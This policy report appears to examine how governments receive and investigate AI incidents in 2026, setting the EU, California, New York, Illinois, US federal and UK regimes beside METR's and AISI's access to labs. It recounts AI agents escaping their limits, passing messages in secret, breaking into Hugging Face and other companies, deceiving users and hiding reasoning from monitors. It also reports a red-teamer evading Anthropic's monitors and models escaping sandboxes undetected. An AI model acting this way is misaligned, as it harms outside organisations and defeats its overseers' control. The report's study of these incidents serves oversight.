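
### Kara's seven recommendations

Kara argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that labs report incidents, that independent people investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the incidents of 2026 illustrate most of them.

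1. **Report near misses.** The events of 5 July at OpenAI harmed nobody outside the company, but they were the clearest warning of what was coming.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** All the incidents described above happened in training or testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, one of OpenAI's pilot assessors, has an interest here, but OpenAI's dates support the point.
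3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI let METR and another AI safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate the breach, but it set the limits. METR (2026) could examine only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and OpenAI's own response was out of scope. Fortune (2026) reported that the investigators had six days on site and no access to the internal model chiefly responsible.
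4. **Make it easier to trace agents to their operators.** Hugging Face had to announce a break-in without knowing whose agents had done it.
5. **Specify which data labs must preserve.** An investigator who arrives weeks later can reconstruct only what the lab has kept. Hugging Face pieced together its account of the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.
6. **Pilot safe harbours**, which limit penalties for companies that report early and candidly.
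7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that labs carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found on 5 July, but its agents were back on the internet three days later.

These changes, especially the third and seventh, would bring a reporting law closer to supervision. But labs would still screen events before reporting them. Google didn't announce its three break-ins because it considered them too minor, and under a vaguely worded law it might not have reported them either.

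### Why near misses matter

Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows only what failed once. Near misses are also more common, which makes trends easier to detect. Suppose a lab's agents break out of their limits 40 times in a quarter, and one breakout in 20 causes harm. The lab then improves its controls and halves the number of breakouts. An official who receives only reports of harm would see a fall from two to one, which could easily be luck. With near misses included, the official would see a fall from 40 to 20, which chance alone would rarely produce if the breakouts are independent of one another.

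The comparison works only if the lab reports as diligently as before. A fall from 40 to 20 could also mean that staff had stopped writing things down. An official could tell the difference with access to the underlying logs, but not from the totals alone.

Near misses are also less informative if they have different causes from serious accidents. At OpenAI, the causes overlapped. The agents that escaped in July used a new flaw in the same internal service that earlier agents had used to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI notes that the July agents' model had been in training while the earlier agents were doing this.

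### Objections to wider reporting

One worry is that labs would send officials too many trivial reports. Agents constantly try odd things, and AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in only 122 attempts at two test challenges. These actions are also hard to count, since AISI's researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. Labs could group related events and report minor ones as periodic totals, reserving urgent reports for cases like 5 July. Continuous supervisors would have less need for individual reports because they could look through the log and ask about whatever seemed serious, though they would still need enough people to read it.

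Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is a harder problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents.

US agencies have since offered a definition in voluntary guidance, which Hoefer summarises. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

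The visa applications fit that definition well. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July fit it less well, because Anthropic had instructed Claude to break into a target and had wrongly told it that everything it could reach was simulated. A lab could argue that the model followed instructions and that the test set-up was at fault. But the break-ins still affected real organisations, so a reporting rule should probably cover harm to outsiders whether or not the agent disobeyed.

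Hoefer points out that companies may also fear incriminating themselves, since a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Matias and Zhang think New York's new AI law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Kara's safe harbours are meant to address the same fear. Staying silent is also risky. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, after the visa case, the leaders of a White House task force warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

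Matias and Zhang also argue that better reporting by frontier labs could still miss incidents involving models whose weights have been released. Anyone can run these models on their own computers, and the developer may never see what goes wrong. In a University of Toronto demonstration in June, publicly available models powered a self-spreading computer worm. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach, and they want reporting duties to extend to the other companies that distribute and deploy AI. Supervisors assigned to the frontier labs would not learn of a worm like that unless someone else reported it.

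## What can governments already require labs to tell them?

Governments can already require frontier labs to disclose a fair amount, but mostly when a lab launches a model or after a serious failure. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine labs that refuse. California requires reports on the most serious incidents and on risks from internal use, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The US federal government and the UK still rely mainly on the labs' cooperation.

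### What the EU can demand

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk, and the European Commission can designate others. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The lab must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

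The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could only deal with labs informally before 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers the Office has gained since then as a series of escalating steps, starting with requests for documents.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act obliges a lab to draw up, and any other information it needs to check whether the lab is complying. Officials can hold a structured dialogue with the lab first, and a panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. Officials could probably meet this requirement for most safety questions, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is so broad. The Commission can fine a lab whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

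If this information is not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules specify that officials could inspect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the infrastructure that hosts it. With the weights, officials could study what happens inside the model as well as what it outputs.

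Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a lab comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the lab offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A lab that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to restrict or recall applies to models on the market, so it gives the Commission no obvious way to halt a training run or stop a lab's own engineers from using a model.

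### What EU officials receive without asking

Most of the regular reporting comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how a lab can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Labs that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, and others must show it another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

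Under that chapter, a lab gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a model report such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Model Report. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a lab acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The lab must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

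This gives officials a document much like a safety case, but it may arrive too late to influence the launch. In the Heron example, the AI Office would receive the report in July, three months after the lab's engineers started using the model. The Code also lets labs decide much of what to disclose. Martino Lena argues that it lists the stages of development at which a lab must disclose information but doesn't define what information is relevant, so a lab can meet the requirements while disclosing little.

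The Code is more specific about serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the lab learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
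| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The lab sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

These deadlines would have mattered more for Google than for OpenAI. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach one day after it realised its agents were responsible. Google knew by July that a Gemini model had broken into three companies, but confirmed it only on 18 September. If those break-ins counted as serious breaches, Google should have told the Commission by early August. Labs send these reports to the AI Office in confidence, so Google may have filed one without the public knowing, or it may have judged the break-ins too minor to count.

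### The dispute over research and testing

The Commission is now using its powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both labs had voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models.

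Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officials had asked the companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

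The investigations may fail because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Both sides can find support in the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents did reach real companies. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape is hardly that. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires labs to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A lab could not do that properly while ignoring everything that happened before launch. The lawyers can reply that Article 55 applies only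 to models a lab has put on the market, so it cannot cover one still in training. The outcome may therefore depend largely on which models the labs were testing, because the exclusion should offer little protection for a model that customers were already using.

If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers begin at launch and don't cover the earlier stages at which the incidents of 2026 occurred. Legislators could fix that by amending the exclusion, but the regime would still be slow to act. The AI Office sent its requests about three months after the Hugging Face breach, partly because it had no enforcement powers until 2 August. Even so, a supervisor already reading OpenAI's incident log would not have needed to start by asking what had happened.

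### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. A lab that trains efficiently could build a very capable model that falls below both computing thresholds. The European Commission could designate such a model anyway, but California's legislature would have to change the definition in SB 53.

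Labs send two kinds of report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. One is a summary of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The lab sends this every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the closest thing in US law to the routine flow of information that supervisors rely on, but SB 53 gives the office no express right to obtain the full assessments or to question the people who wrote them.

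The other kind of report concerns "critical safety incidents". A lab has 15 days from discovering one to tell the office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
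- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The legal threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes it as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

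GovAI reports that the Californian officials concluded the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, and the definitions explain why. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception category arguably applies, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not their honesty. But officials would have had to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI, when they had mainly exploited flaws in its systems, and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

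A lab would have to report losing control of a model if one person broke a wrist as a result, but probably not if the model broke into another company and nobody was hurt. The same reasoning would seem to exclude Google's three break-ins, the visa applications and the false tip to the police from the reporting requirement.

*Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, yet it did not require a report on one of the best-documented incidents of the year. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

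From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish anonymised, aggregated summaries of incidents each year. Until then, outsiders have little way of telling whether labs have filed many reports or none. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, which brought it closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions are much the same as California's, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen below New York's threshold too.

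*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. A lab in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, who can tell officials things a lab leaves out of its reports.

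New York is creating an oversight office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will be able to make rules, so it could ask for more information without a new statute. The department also has long experience examining companies, which an emergency-management agency lacks.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms are nearly identical. Illinois adds one major duty, an independent audit of large developers' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

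Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. If the breach had been reportable under every rule and all the rules had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The warnings that officials could have used came on 27 June and 5 July, and none of these rules clearly required a lab to report them. Legislators would gain more by widening the definitions of a reportable incident to include near misses than by cutting a 15-day deadline to three days.

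John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing technical standards into statute, but a weaker one against supervision, because supervisors use their judgement and can change their questions when the technology changes. The argument might even favour supervision over a fixed list of reportable incidents, which can also become outdated.

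The state laws may change. KPMG (2026) notes that the federal government may challenge some of them under an executive order on state AI laws, but also that the states' convergence could turn their requirements into a de facto national standard. All three laws allow for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that labs can satisfy some state duties by meeting substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, a federal standard for incident reports can count as equivalent even if it doesn't require labs to report to the state. If the federal government created such a standard, state officials could stop receiving incident reports unless federal officials passed them on.

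### What Washington asks for

The federal government has demanded prompt incident reports without passing a law that requires them. In October, after the visa case, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, warned labs against "delayed notification." They also said they would not tolerate inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force is building on an accord that AI chief executives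 signed with President Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". A lab that reported late would therefore risk angering the government, but late reporting alone would not break a federal reporting law.

That anger could still harm a lab. In June, the government issued a directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its launch. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links the directive to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak and to concerns about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", a phrase from export-control law. Labs that have seen such a directive will probably take the task force's demand seriously. But a lab deciding whether to report a borderline case has no statutory definition to consult, and officials have no agreed penalty to apply. Labs could also be less candid if they fear an unpredictable response.

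Federal officials see many models before release. In May, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. A later executive order provides for the government to preview certain models before other outside partners. Participation is voluntary, and the threshold that determines which models qualify is classified, so the public cannot check whether the government has seen a particular model.

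Under these arrangements, officials learn about models at one stage of their development, but they have no right to follow a model through training and internal use or to require changes if a test goes badly.

### What voluntary access cannot guarantee in the UK

The UK government has more technical expertise than most, but the country has no law devoted to frontier AI safety. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the AI minister made a statement on the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The statement announced no duty to report incidents, but it promised £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build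 the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

Narayan argued that existing best practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That may be true, but it leaves open who checks that labs follow best practice. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill places duties on critical services such as hospitals and energy companies, which may be victims of AI attacks, but the minister did not propose similar duties for the labs. The minister also acknowledged that the organisations the agents attacked had met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions, so better defences may not be enough.

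In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, took a different view. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee found that because the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, it cannot be sure of seeing a model before launch or hearing about incidents. It also found that a company does not have to act when the institute thinks its model is less safe than the company does.

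Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to Martino Lena, and a few days later it committed to hosting outside evaluators. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, but the institute had no power to require access before release. A government that relies on voluntary testing may lose access to the model it most wants to examine.

Disagreement about safety is the hardest problem to solve with more cooperation. Suppose the institute finds that a model can help an inexperienced person plan a cyberattack, but the lab considers its safeguards sufficient. The institute can explain its findings, publish some of them or alert ministers, but it cannot delay the launch.

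The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. Six closely match what a continuous supervisor would provide: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reports, and the power to stop deployment. The other four concern liability, whistleblowers, open-weight models, and definitions of acceptable harm.

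A British law would still have limited reach. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but officials would find it much harder to inspect a training run in California. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law.

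### How close these regimes come to supervision

The table shows what officials can obtain or do under rules specific to frontier AI. General laws, such as those on hacking or personal data, may give them further powers.

| Jurisdiction | Periodic reports | Incident reports | Documents on demand | Model access | Interviews or inspection | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model reports at launch, with regular updates, from labs that sign the Code | Within 2 to 15 days for Code signatories | Yes, to check compliance | Yes, if documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | Draft rules cover technical inspection; Articles 91 to 93 give no express right to interview staff | Can restrict or recall a model on the market |
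| California | Summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No standing right | No | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | Within 72 hours | No standing right, but the new office can make rules | No | No | No |
| Illinois | Similar to California, plus an independent audit | Similar definition to California's | No standing right | No | No | No |
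| US federal government | None | Demanded, but no specific law requires them | Voluntary | Voluntary, through CAISI | Voluntary | No general power |
| UK | None | None | Voluntary | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No |

The EU comes closest, with powers that amount to a good part of what Wills means by supervision. Its officials can require answers from labs, test models themselves and take a model off the market. These powers are weakest before launch, when a lab could most easily change its plans. Officials also don't routinely see incident logs or deployment plans, and no law assigns particular officials to follow one lab. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which could provide much of that missing contact, but the Commission would first have to settle whether its powers cover what the teams would see.

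New York may move closer to continuous supervision over time, because its new office can expand what labs must report. California already receives regular information about labs' internal use of their models, but its officials have little power to follow it up. The EU gets this information mainly through model reports. Staff at the British and American testing bodies have examined many unreleased models and may understand them better than most regulators do, but they need the labs' consent to examine each new one.

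## What have outsiders learned from access inside the labs?

Outsiders with access have learned about unpublished incidents, weaknesses in a lab's monitoring and the true scale of the Hugging Face breach. Most of this comes from the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither had a right to see any of it, and in METR's case the labs could remove non-public details before publication.

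### METR's trial of regular access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a trial of regular access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

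The assessment covered whatever the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they planned to release it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model at launch, when the lab may already have been using it internally for months.

METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations without staff knowing, but could not have kept them going against a determined effort to shut them down.

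METR published the report on 19 May, about three months after the assessment began and 64 days after the period it covered ended. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages between 8 and 13 May, after METR had stopped collecting evidence but before anyone outside had read its findings. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, and a second report does not seem to have come out yet. All the OpenAI incidents from May to July therefore fell between assessments. Officials assigned to OpenAI would have been there during the incidents, though they might still have missed the early signs.

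### Findings that were not in system cards

METR drew on system cards and other public sources, its own tests, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

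METR could ask four labs about their internal experience, so its failure to find a case of such behaviour is better evidence that none had occurred than a system card that doesn't mention any, since a lab may simply have left it out. The labs could still have withheld something from METR.

The companies also told METR about their models' architecture. From this, METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, where monitors could read it. METR also tested how well models performed without writing out their reasoning, which outsiders can do too, but such tests provide much weaker evidence than knowing how a model works.

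A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's agents and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, the researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which were the equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for models at the time to do the same. An outsider who had seen only Anthropic's description of its monitoring could not have discovered the weakness or how much reading the written reasoning would compensate for it.

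Outside review may also improve what a lab publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. METR then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along similar lines. If METR's questions prompted those changes, the review helped readers who will never see the private material.

### What the labs kept back

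METR reports that each company in its pilot could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and the decisions it made during the pilot.

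Any company could also have left the pilot before approving disclosures, and METR would not have told the public. A company with alarming results would have the strongest reason to leave, so the companies that finish such an exercise may look safer than those that started it. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, since the most obvious candidates stayed in. In a second round, readers would at least notice if one of the original four was missing.

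The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required such approval.

METR also had to take the companies' word for some things, including that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Even if true, such statements don't rule out a lab having done so by accident. Google, for example, mistakenly applied a penalty to a model's reasoning during training. An official with access to training records could check for both intentional and accidental training of this kind.

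### Six days at OpenAI

METR's later work on the Hugging Face breach better shows what follow-up questions can achieve. The public had believed that one or two agents attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had been exchanging messages.

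The three investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. To check that this was enough, METR tried to trace 100 random messages to agents in the transcripts. It estimated that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit, so an investigator with only the first batch would have published a weaker account.

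OpenAI was helpful, and METR praised the nine researchers who answered its questions in depth. But the terms gave OpenAI considerable control, as the table shows.

| | Four-company pilot | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | 16 February to 16 March | 26 June to 13 July, OpenAI's choice |
| Access to models | Each company's most capable internal models | Transcripts, but not the main model involved |
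| Who set the questions? | METR, working with the companies | Both sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI requested |
| What could the company remove? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Time from start to publication | 92 days | 28 days |

Some of these restrictions had understandable reasons. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model after the breach and that its own researchers could not use it either. To protect intellectual property, it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had contained more than a hundred. But METR also could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI said it started the investigation period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day. METR could not check whether this had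 happened earlier.

METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in, and it acknowledges that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions. A supervisor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Even with complete access, the investigators could not have read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, so the team used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. It found no case of Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

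This work used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised METR's usage limit tenfold over the three visits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that other outside testers are struggling with the cost of computing power. A government supervisor would need a large computing budget or a rule requiring labs to provide the computing power. Checking one lab's transcripts with another developer's model would also be wise, though the first lab might well object to sharing them.

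### What the UK government's testers have found

AISI has used its access to several labs to track whether AI models are becoming less monitorable. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. AISI then tracked this in its tests of unreleased models. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

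One test measured the difficulty of problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

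In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures sound worse than they are because Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, only about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The version AISI tested also had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The trend is still worrying, because a monitor that cannot rely on a model's reasoning has to detect escapes from the model's actions.

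These results also show how quickly a one-off assessment can become outdated. In the spring, METR judged that monitoring models' reasoning would probably work because models needed to write it down for hard tasks. That may still be true of the hardest tasks, since 40 minutes of competition maths is much less than the days or weeks of software work that agents now do. But the gap has narrowed in less than nine months. Only repeated testing, like that in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), can reveal such a change.

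OpenAI had already disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. AISI added a comparison across labs by running the same tests on different labs' models, including versions without safeguards, which the public cannot use. This comparison is hard to make from separate system cards because each lab chooses its own tests.

The newest model in the sandbox test, codenamed DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. AISI has not disclosed which company made it. The secrecy may protect an unreleased product, but it prevents customers and politicians from asking the company about the result.

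Officials who run their own tests can also cause the kind of incident they are looking for. After agents in an AISI test acted against real people in July, the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. AISI was not ready to resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, so for about two months the UK government could not run some of the tests most relevant to the summer's incidents.

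### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

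The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, reported being told that the dismissal was for how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and deny leaking information to the press. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

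It's unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable confidentiality rule, which any company that invites outsiders in will need, or it may have punished someone for being too open with an investigator. Either way, an employee who gets a question from METR now has a reason to say less. Korbak and colleagues fear this, and argue that staff have been left guessing what they may share. Access is much less useful if researchers are afraid to talk, because much of what METR learned at OpenAI depended on their willingness to explain how the company had assembled its data and where the gaps were.

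The terms of access can also change. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published its own priorities and principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. When OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

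Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the September accord with the White House. Its protocols also cover dispute resolution and discussions with employees, which could help prevent another argument like the one over METR. But no law prevented OpenAI from offering less than its chief executive had promised.

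### What would need legal power

Access that the labs agreed to give was enough to produce the private incident reports, the facts about model architecture, the new count of agents in the Hugging Face attack and AISI's comparison across labs. Officials with the same access and enough technical skill could probably have learned as much without any power to compel answers.

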